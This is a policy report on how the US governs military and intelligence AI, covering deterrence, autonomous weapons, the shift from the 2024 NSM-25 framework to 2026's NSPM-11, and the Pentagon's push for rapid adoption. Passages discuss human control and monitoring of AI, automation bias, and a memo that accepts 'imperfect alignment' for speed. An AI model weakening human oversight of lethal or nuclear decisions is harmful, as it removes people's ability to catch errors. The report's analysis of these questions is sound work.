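# Governing military and intelligence use of AI: deterrence and safeguards in nuclear and other security domains

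## How governments use AI in defence and intelligence

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft documents, sort intelligence, plan operations and guide weapons. Some of the software recognises patterns in images or radio signals, and some consists of large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded four makers of such models (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers. Governments want AI because they expect it to speed up their forces and deter rivals, but they limit its use because an error can kill people, violate rights or, at the extreme, start a nuclear war.

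### What deterrence requires

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail or that its losses would outweigh its gains. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDN 1/19* (2019), a doctrine note for British commanders, sets three conditions. The defender must have the capability to carry out its threat, and the adversary must believe that it does. The threat must be credible, meaning that the adversary expects the defender to go through with it. The defender must also communicate the threat, since it deters only those who have received and understood it. Communicating AI capabilities is awkward because armed forces keep much of their software secret, and a system cannot deter a rival that has never heard of it.

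A defender can deter an attack by punishment, threatening losses far larger than anything the attacker could win, or by denial, persuading the attacker that the attack will fail. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a journal article on denial strategies, credits the distinction to the strategist Glenn Snyder, who drew it in 1961. The British note gives the example of Israel, which has used both against rocket fire from Gaza. For denial, its Iron Dome system computes where each rocket will land and fires automatically at those heading for populated areas. When there are too many rockets, Israeli forces strike Hamas targets as punishment.

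Nuclear deterrence rests mainly on punishment, so it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. According to Wirtz (2018), in *How Does Nuclear Deterrence Differ from Conventional Deterrence?*, American planners in the 1960s wanted to be able to destroy 70 per cent of Soviet industry and 30 per cent of the population, which they estimated would require 440 equivalent megatons. They designed bombers, land-based missiles and submarines so that each force could deliver that much alone after a Soviet first strike. An opponent can do very little about such a threat. Conventional threats are "contestable", a term Wirtz borrows, because the opponent can fight back and may expect to win. Most military AI serves conventional forces, so most of whatever deterrent value it has is also contestable.

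Nobody can measure that value with confidence either, because a potential attacker may hold back for many reasons. The British ministry concedes that attempts to quantify the effect have failed.

### Uses of AI, by what an error would cost

AI mistakes do the least harm in office work, where a bad draft needs correcting or, if nobody catches it, causes some embarrassment. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff commercial chatbots. Six months later the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said the platform had 1.5 million users, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). He gave the example of an annual report to Congress, for which staff load the source papers and get a draft in five hours instead of 200. Fortune (2026) noted that fewer than half of the department's employees use the tools and that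 the quality of the output is still in doubt.

A logistics mistake can lose a load or leave a unit without ammunition. Drones and ground robots in Ukraine carry supplies and bring out the wounded, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, describes software-assisted navigation as routine there. Cyber defenders use software to find intruders in a network, and an enemy can take control of the network if the software misses one. Some of this work protects the systems that carry nuclear orders, as the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in June 2026.

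Analysts use AI to process more images, intercepts and reports than they could read themselves. Scharre and Depp single out its support for analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran. Errors in intelligence analysis cause harm when people believe them. A false conclusion can lead a commander to target the wrong building or an agency to put an innocent person under surveillance.

Targeting means deciding what to strike, when and with which weapon. Accounts of AI's role differ. Michael maintains that specialists draw up target lists "independent of AI" and that software only helps choose when to strike, based on the weather and the positions of friendly forces. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) cites reports that the military used Claude in systems that helped identify targets in Iran. The two accounts would be partly compatible if software proposed targets and specialists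 compiled the list, though that list would hardly be independent of AI.

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could already find and destroy enemy radars by itself, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is less clear whether anyone has fielded a modern, general version. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence on a Russian drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find, choose and hit a target without an operator. Bondar and Mande say that no country has yet achieved this and that Russia has come closest, though they later describe Russian systems in Ukraine as fully autonomous. A targeting error by such a weapon does the same harm as any other, but fewer people are in a position to catch it. The Pentagon is meanwhile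 organising for more of these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for a new command devoted to autonomous warfare.

The most harmful errors would come in nuclear warning and planning, where leaders who mistook a false alarm for a real attack could start a nuclear war. Warning and planning are part of nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, procedures and communications through which a state detects an attack and decides on, orders or withholds nuclear use. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, described two possible uses of AI in this area. Software might detect an incoming attack sooner, giving a president more time to decide. It might also recommend strike options, for instance by working out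 which targets other weapons have already destroyed. Scharre and Depp judge that the Pentagon currently gives nuclear uses much lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

This order is rough because errors in one use of AI can spread to others. A mistranslated sentence in an office file does damage only when an analyst cites it and a planner relies on the analyst's work.

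### One target, from detection to strike

Much of this software is decision support, which gathers, ranks or interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who decides. Autonomy begins when the system acts on a selection it made itself. To see where a person can step in, suppose a missile launcher stands at the edge of a wood.

1. A reconnaissance drone films the launcher, and recognition software marks it on a screen. An analyst can reject the mark.
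2. Planning software ranks the launcher against other possible targets and proposes a weapon and a time. A staff officer can strike it off the list.
3. A commander approves the attack or refuses it.
4. A crew launches an armed drone. Its pilot can turn it away for as long as the radio link holds.
5. The drone dives. On early versions of the American Switchblade 600, operators gave up control only at this point, and after it nobody can intervene.

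Bondar and Mande find that a single strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. Autonomy could save most of that labour, but it would also remove people who might notice a targeting mistake, such as a timber lorry identified as a launcher.

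With a person in the loop, the system waits at step 3 until somebody approves the attack. With a person on the loop, the system goes from selection to attack by itself, but a supervisor can stop it until the final dive. Without a supervisor, the last human decision is to activate the weapon, which may happen before the launcher comes into view. US policy does not require a person in the loop. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, a commander can satisfy this by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

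The same hardware can run in more than one of these modes. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone, as having an operator on the loop. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each attack, Just Security reports. An outsider could not tell from inspecting the drone which rule its owner applies.

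The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is also unclear. The directive applies the term to weapons that attack only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, it is uncertain whether the commander or the drones selected those targets. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon to also cover the software that assigns targets to drones.

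In April 2026 the Pentagon approved but did not publish a revised targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg story. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But human approval is little safeguard if the approver simply trusts the system's output, a tendency that researchers call automation bias.

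### Who makes the rules, and how fast they can change

Six layers of rules bear on these uses. Broadly, the ones that bind most parties are the slowest to change.

The law of war requires forces to distinguish military targets from civilians and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain, and only states acting together can rewrite its treaties. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons, as the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* sets out. The United States never ratified that protocol, but a Pentagon directive still requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon, according to the institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. New treaty law on autonomous weapons has proved much harder to agree on. States have discussed these weapons since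 2014 in a UN forum that works by consensus, and the institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes delegations as still sharply divided in March 2026.

Congress usually legislates for the armed forces through the annual defence authorisation act. On autonomous weapons, it has mostly required the Pentagon to provide information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon must report changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, submit a yearly account of the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and notify Congress of waivers. As of April 2026, Congress had passed no legislation on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported in July on a bill from three House members that would, for five years, require commanders to confirm AI-generated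 targets with a non-AI source. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would order the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

A president can issue or cancel a national security memorandum with a signature. The Biden administration's memorandum on AI, NSM-25, lasted from October 2024 to June 2026, when the Trump administration replaced it with NSPM-11.

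The Pentagon's leadership controls the department's directives, and the time between revisions varies widely. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023; NSPM-11 then allowed 90 days for the next update and required a review every year after that. Lower-level guidance can change even faster. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes rules that an official signed on 31 August and that took effect on 8 September. The deputy secretary may also waive the senior-level review of an autonomous weapon in case of "urgent military need", without any revision to the directive.

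A government's contract with an AI company binds only those two parties, who can amend it whenever they agree. The most common purchasing route treats AI as ordinary commercial software, which limits the government's power to demand more than the usual commercial terms (Washington Technology, *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, 2026). But the Pentagon buys so much technology that its terms can become de facto rules well beyond the military (Axios, *AI policy's new power center*, 2026). In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls governing military AI this way "regulation by contract" and considers it profoundly inadequate.

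A company's usage policy states what customers may not do with its product. The company can change the policy on its own, and the policy works only as long as the customer accepts it. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

Views on what the rules should be fall into three groups. Some people, including Bondar and Mande, favour rapid adoption, arguing that rivals are already learning from combat and that prolonged caution has its own dangers. Others want binding law to ban some uses outright, as UN Secretary-General António Guterres does for lethal autonomous weapons. A third group would permit each use only once the armed forces can test it and keep it under control.

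## What US rules required in 2024 and what they require now

In October 2024 the Biden administration banned US national security agencies from using AI in certain ways and set a procedure for the riskier uses it still allowed. President Trump cancelled both the bans and the procedure in June 2026. The agencies' use of AI is now governed by existing law, the accountability of their own commanders and directors, and a set of policies that the president ordered officials to write within months.

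### The 2024 bans

Both administrations wanted the agencies to adopt AI. In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), Biden (2024) warned that the country could lose ground to competitors unless it moved with "responsible speed". The detailed rules were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It covered AI in national security systems (government systems for intelligence, military command and similar work) but left autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09.

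The framework banned nine uses of AI, but some of these bans added little to existing law. Agencies could not use AI to unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer, or to unlawfully disadvantage people because of their race, religion, sex or similar traits, which was already illegal without AI. They also could not profile, target or track people "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights, but the word "solely" left room for software that weighed protest attendance along with other data.

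Three more bans were conditional. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, but only after rigorous testing and with trained staff responsible for the estimate. It could circulate intelligence reports based only on AI output if it warned the reader. It could use AI to infer people's emotional state from data about them only for a lawful and justified reason, such as looking after the health of consenting staff.

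The remaining bans were firmer. Agencies could not use AI to infer a person's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on a person's immigration status. They also could not remove people from any step critical to advising a president on whether to start or stop using nuclear weapons, or to carrying out that decision.

All nine bans applied to AI that an agency used "with the intent or purpose" of doing what they prohibited, so an agency whose software did so by accident had not clearly violated them.

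### The 2024 procedure for riskier uses

Agencies could pursue high-impact uses, a category below the banned ones, if they took precautions. A use was high-impact if the AI's output served as a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights or safety, among other things. The framework presumed that certain activities were high-impact, including identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or other security threat, and producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone. The list also covered work on dangerous chemical, biological and nuclear materials, and malicious software that could rewrite itself or spread without human oversight.

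Before using such a system, an agency had to write a risk and impact assessment. In it, the agency had to explain what the system was for, show that it suited the task better than the alternatives, describe how it might fail and judge the quality of its data. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system under the framework. The agency also had to test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have it evaluated by a reviewer who had not helped to develop it. It had to train operators, counter automation bias, make clear who was accountable and give staff a way to report misuse. The agency had to keep monitoring the system once it was in use, and each year it had to send the president's national security adviser an inventory of all its high-impact AI uses.

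An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for a particular system, for up to a year at a time, but could not waive the nine bans. To grant a waiver, the officer had to find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer had to notify the head of the agency and the national security adviser within three days of granting it. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies also had to publish a yearly count of their waivers. But nobody outside the executive branch had to approve a waiver, and the officer who granted waivers was also responsible for removing barriers to AI use.

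Agencies had until 22 April 2025, three months after Trump took office, to start following these practices. His administration was therefore responsible for almost all of the period when the procedure was supposed to operate.

### The four pillars of 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out four policy "pillars". Under the adoption pillar, agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers" and give their staff broad access to the most advanced models without delay. Adaptation means preferring commercial and open-source products from a range of suppliers, and customising or building software where those products do not meet security or mission needs.

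The assurance requirements are the closest to the old procedure. Agencies must test their AI systems and ensure that the systems operate lawfully, and no company may be able to disable or alter a system without the government's approval. The systems must also have four properties, which the memorandum defines. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust system maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions. A steerable system is one whose internal behaviour people can shape so that it pursues the objectives they set. A controllable system is one that people can monitor, including the results of its actions, and correct when necessary.

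These definitions concern whether a system does what its owner wants. Software that accurately picked out the supporters of an opposition party could have all four properties. Controllability also does not require a person to approve an action in advance, so a human on the loop would be enough.

The accountability rules bar agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders, directors and agency heads are responsible for ensuring that their organisations respect civil liberties and privacy law.

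| | October 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Nine, including removing the human from nuclear decisions | No detailed list; general bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| Riskier uses | A high-impact category with minimum practices | No category; a governance policy to follow |
| Testing | Realistic tests before high-impact use; independent evaluation where practicable | Testing for all adopted AI; standard methods to follow |
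| Waivers | Excuse an agency from a minimum practice for up to a year | Let an agency keep a supplier that repeatedly breaks the policy for up to a year |
| Records | Annual inventory and published waiver counts | Reporting rules to follow in the governance policy |
| Responsibility | Chief AI officers, governance boards and a human chain of command | Commanders, directors and agency heads |

The two regimes have more in common than the table shows. Both rely on testing and a human chain of command, call for rules close to those of civilian agencies, and have a classified annex. The new memorandum also added provisions with little or no counterpart in 2024, including the terms for suppliers and a yearly review of Directive 3000.09.

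But some of what NSPM-11 dropped has no visible replacement. The 2024 framework's ban relating to nuclear launch is gone, and the published text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. The classified annex may address the subject, and other US policies on nuclear launch do not depend on the framework. NSPM-11 also dropped the framework's instruction that military AI follow the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of principles the United States announced in 2023. NSM-25 referred expressly to international humanitarian and human rights law, whereas NSPM-11 refers to "applicable laws", though the law of war binds US forces either way.

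Trump cancelled NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on the day he signed the new memorandum but gave officials 90 days to write the governance policy, leaving a gap in the rules. "Associated guidance" plainly includes the framework, and it might also include the rules that individual departments wrote to implement it.

### One surveillance tool under both regimes

Suppose an intelligence agency wants software that uses the travel, contacts and social media posts of a million US residents to score how likely each person is to be planning an attack. Analysts would use the scores to decide whom to watch. If 100 of the million were planning an attack, and the software flagged 90 of them but also flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, it would flag 9,999 people by mistake, and more than 99 per cent of the people it flagged would be innocent.

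Under the 2024 rules, the ban on tracking people solely for exercising their rights probably would not have covered the tool, because it also uses data on travel and contacts. The tool would still have counted as high-impact, since it classifies people as suspected threats to inform decisions that could affect their rights. The agency would have had to show in writing that the tool was better than other ways of finding suspects. A realistic test should have shown roughly how many of the flags were wrong. The agency would also have had to check whether the tool made more mistakes about some ethnic or religious groups than others, and to teach its analysts that most high scores were false alarms.

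The procedure had weaknesses even if everybody followed it. The agency itself would have decided whether finding 90 attackers justified 9,999 mistakes, and its chief AI officer could have waived the independent evaluation. The people flagged would not have found out, because the framework's duty to notify people about AI decisions covered only federal personnel.

Under NSPM-11, the main question is whether the law authorises the surveillance. If it does, the memorandum does not require a written assessment of how the tool affects the people it scores. The agency must test the tool, but it counts as reliable if it performs "as required", and the agency sets the requirement. If the agency required software that catches 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other people, this tool would pass. The agency's director would be accountable for any breach of civil liberties, but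 somebody would have to discover the breach first, and the memorandum itself does not require an inventory in which an overseer could find the tool.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, points out in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional and privacy protections also apply to noncitizens in the country. The memorandum cannot remove those protections, and it separately requires agencies to respect the Constitution. But staff who rely on it for guidance may check the tool's effect on citizens and ignore its effect on noncitizens.

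### What officials had produced by December 2026

The memorandum set two main deadlines. By 3 September 2026, 90 days after the signing, officials had to produce:

- the governance policy for AI in national security systems
- an updated Directive 3000.09
- the classified annex
- a plan for giving agencies enough computing power, including a test range for national security AI.

The 120-day orders were due on 3 October. Two directly concern safeguards. One calls for a joint strategy for managing AI risk, and the other for standard methods for testing and evaluation. The rest are mostly about speed and capacity. Agencies had to change their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the newest models from several companies, set up exchanges for sharing data and models, and work with companies to protect their AI from theft. They also had to develop a training curriculum and start recruiting a reserve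 of outside experts.

Neither the governance policy nor the revised directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. Officials may have finished them without publishing them, so they may not be late. The public cannot check on the classified annex. It is also unclear whether the testing methods and the risk strategy are complete. White House officials must review both before publication, and some of the testing methods may be classified.

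The governance policy matters most because it could restore much of what the framework required. The president told its drafters to stay as close as appropriate to M-25-21, the April 2025 rules for civilian agencies, which still have a high-impact category that requires testing and impact assessments. But the drafters are the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which usually deals with cybersecurity. A week after NSPM-11, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* set out how the committee governs the cybersecurity of national security systems. The 2024 framework put privacy and civil liberties officials on each agency's AI governance board, but NSPM-11 gives them no named role in writing the new policy.

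The risk strategy may be narrower than its name implies. Its stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, and its guidance must set "baseline AI security practices". That covers an intruder stealing or corrupting the surveillance tool, but not the tool flagging an innocent person while working normally. NSPM-11 defines only AI security, whereas NSM-25 also defined AI safety, which included harm from accidents and misapplication.

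The Pentagon has shown that it can publish detailed AI rules. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, under a software instruction that took effect on 8 September, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified. A person must approve any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models they used. The instruction does not appear to be one of the documents that NSPM-11 ordered, and it covers only how the Pentagon writes software.

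### Whether the change removed guardrails

EPIC concludes that the administration removed the guardrails without replacing them with a comparable framework. This is correct as a description of the published rules. The memorandum tells agencies to respect civil liberties but, as EPIC complains, gives them little guidance on how to do so.

Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, see it differently in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, their separate assessments of the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations. Vinh Nguyen, once the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum is "neither deregulation nor acceleration" but an attempt to manage the agencies' dependence on models that they did not build and could not replicate. The government does this by using contracts to make sure that the models are secure,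 tested and under its control. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring likewise expects the four pillars to become contract requirements.

This explains what the memorandum added better than what it dropped. Most of the nine bans concerned what agencies do to people, so the government could have kept them and still imposed terms on its suppliers. Under Biden, a civilian standards body tested frontier models voluntarily submitted to it for dangers to the public, while each agency evaluated the systems it planned to use for national security. Nguyen's contrast between that civilian testing and the new approach, which brings testing in-house, is therefore weaker than it sounds.

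Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the last update of Directive 3000.09, sees more continuity than change. He approves of making commanders accountable, which the Biden memorandum also did, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the policy. *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, by Rocco of an advocacy group, is more favorable and welcomes the updated policies and the plans to hire technical talent.

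How much the agencies lost also depends on how closely they followed written guidance before, and a recent audit suggests that the Pentagon did so inconsistently. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on how the Pentagon had applied six principles for responsible AI that it adopted in 2021. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, but four said that their project's requirements did not match them, and three did not know whether anybody would monitor the system after deployment. The sample is too small to give reliable proportions, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review,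 pointed to the principles' weak standing, saying, "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day". The office that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

The 2024 framework was stronger than the 2021 memo because it named officials and set reporting duties, so agencies might have followed it more closely. But rules protect few people if agencies lack the staff to apply them, and this is a problem for the new regime too. Nguyen concedes that the assurance standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. The GAO found that the Pentagon's independent testing office had significantly cut its civilian staff, including people who assessed individual weapons programmes, after an order from the defence secretary in May 2025. If the shortage lasts, the GAO expects the office to struggle to judge whether weapons work as they should.

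Both former officials want Congress to put the central limits into law, which the next president could not cancel alone. Congress has made a start on testing by ordering the Pentagon, in the defence act for fiscal 2026, to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 act would go further and restore parts of the 2024 list, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June 2026. The bill would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon and from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. It had not reached the Senate floor at the time of the report.

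## The case for rapid adoption as a form of deterrence

The Pentagon's leaders believe the United States will be safest if its armed forces adopt AI faster than any rival's. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, turned this belief into policy in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, which committed the Pentagon, renamed the Department of War by the administration, to becoming an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its users intend. The memorandum does not define alignment or estimate either risk.

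Advocates of rapid adoption argue that AI gives a decisive advantage to the side that gathers information and acts on it fastest, so rivals will adopt it whatever the United States does. If the United States is visibly ahead, they will expect to lose a war and will not start one. Delay therefore leads to deaths, both among troops who lack equipment they could have had and in wars that a stronger force would have prevented. Advocates also argue that the armed forces do not need to wait for new safeguards, because commanders and elected leaders already answer for the use of force.

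### What the January memorandum ordered

Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects":

| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Combat | Have elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Combat | Develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, from campaign plans to strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Combat | Speed up simulations, to stay ahead of opponents who use AI |
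| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Move deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Office work | Give three million staff access to leading commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | Office work | Work out how to build and deploy AI agents for routine tasks |

Each project has a single leader, who reports monthly to the Pentagon's senior officials and had six months to arrange a first demonstration. Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, under contracts that permit "any lawful use". A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

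Three days later, Hegseth told an audience in Texas that the Pentagon would treat barriers in testing and contracting as operational risks, according to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy has since adopted the same trade-off between speed and alignment. The Navy measures success mainly by the time between capturing new data and acting on it.

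Staff have taken up the office tools quickly. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. That is about two-thirds of the workforce. There is less public evidence of progress in the wider programme. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations and, as of August, had not commented on the projects' status.

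### Speed and the behaviour of rivals

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has made the case for speed most bluntly, saying in January that "speed defines victory in the AI era" (GovCIO Media & Research, *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*). He aims to help troops be faster, more precise and "as lethal as possible" (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that he also thinks the Pentagon used too little AI in the past.

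The war with Iran is the best public evidence for this premise. US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven targeting software, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. But Iran was a much weaker opponent, and a faster strike rate helps less against a rival with comparable forces and its own AI. The number of strikes also does not show how many hit the right target.

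Hegseth and Stanley both argue that the United States cannot opt out. Hegseth said in January that the Pentagon had been running a "peacetime science fair" while potential adversaries ran a "wartime arms race". Stanley called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament". Whether rivals would match US restraint is a separate question about race dynamics and what each side can verify. Even if they would not, it does not follow that the United States must adopt every AI system quickly. A rival's attack drones are a reason to speed up drone defences, but a poor reason to shorten the testing of software that summarises intelligence.

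Hegseth replies that nobody can predict which inventions will matter. In the January speech, he accused the old system of "hubris" for assuming that officials could foresee how an invention would become a weapon decades later. This is a good argument for trying many inventions at once, but a weaker one for deploying them all, since armed forces can experiment with a system without relying on it in combat.

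### Counting delay as a risk

Hegseth turned this view into procedure on 28 September 2026, when he signed a memorandum on equipment that detects and stops hostile drones. According to ExecutiveGov, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that runs the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

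The memorandum also shortens the reviews. Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. One service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a change creates a new risk. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials must issue interim approvals so that troops can use the equipment while the longer paperwork continues. The rules on when troops may use the equipment stay the same.

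A corrected version followed on 5 November. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected version tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrections mostly concerned which lawyers handle the reviews.

Counter-drone equipment suits rapid adoption because the danger is immediate. Suppose that drones kill one soldier a month at a base, that a new jammer would prevent these deaths, and that fully testing the jammer would take three months. Three soldiers would die during the test. If the test has a 10 per cent chance of finding a serious fault, waiting for it saves lives on average only if that fault would have killed more than 30 people, which is unlikely unless the faulty jammer caused an airliner to crash.

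The balance is different for software that proposes targets. Three months of peacetime testing lead to no deaths unless a war breaks out in the meantime. But if the software were wrong about 1 per cent of targets, it would propose ten wrong targets on the first day of a campaign as fast as the one in Iran. An approver who has to justify every refusal but faces no equal pressure over approvals would tend to approve such software.

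In his January memorandum, Hegseth tells staff to approach these trade-offs "as if we were at war". That makes delay look harmful even when no war is near. This approach is easier to defend if rapid adoption prevents wars, because slow testing in peacetime could then also lead to deaths. The case for speed outside current combat therefore depends heavily on whether a lead in AI deters adversaries.

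### Whether rivals can see the lead

The officials say little about deterrence. They mostly argue that AI will help the United States win, and the January memorandum mentions deterrence only in its description of Project Grant. Hegseth told the Texas audience that the reforms would make US forces "more ready to deter and, if necessary, win a future fight", which implies deterrence by denial.

Secrecy makes it harder for rapid AI adoption to deter adversaries, because foreign intelligence services can count ships and missile silos but cannot easily judge software on a classified network. The January memorandum puts some of its AI initiatives in classified annexes.

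Supporters can answer that a rival does not need to see the code, because it can try the commercial models that the Pentagon buys and could watch the results in Iran. This is fair, but a rival watching the Iran campaign could count the strikes without learning how much the software had contributed. If it credited the strikes to aircraft and munitions, AI would not deter it.

Budgets are easier to see. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) sought over $74 billion for drones and counter-drone technology under the slogan "peace through strength", more than the $71.4 billion it sought for the whole nuclear enterprise. One office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would get $54.6 billion, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Not all of this money is for AI,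 since some of the drones have remote pilots. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon also wanted $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.

Congress may not provide most of the money. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) put $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy in a separate $350 billion request. The administration hoped to pass it through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. According to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*, White House budget director Russell Vought said on 5 December that reconciliation was no longer an option, though the White House still hopes to reach its total by other means. The Senate's regular spending bill contains $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone equipment. Congressional support also looks tenuous for the Autonomous Warfare Command, which the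 Pentagon wants to establish by next October. A rival could not tell from these documents how much of what the Pentagon wants it will actually get.

### Whether the lead lasts

Rivals may be able to copy a lead that they can see. Elbaum (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that adversaries can harvest the logic of the publicly released models underneath the Pentagon's systems without breaking into the systems themselves. Distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, can transfer much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost.

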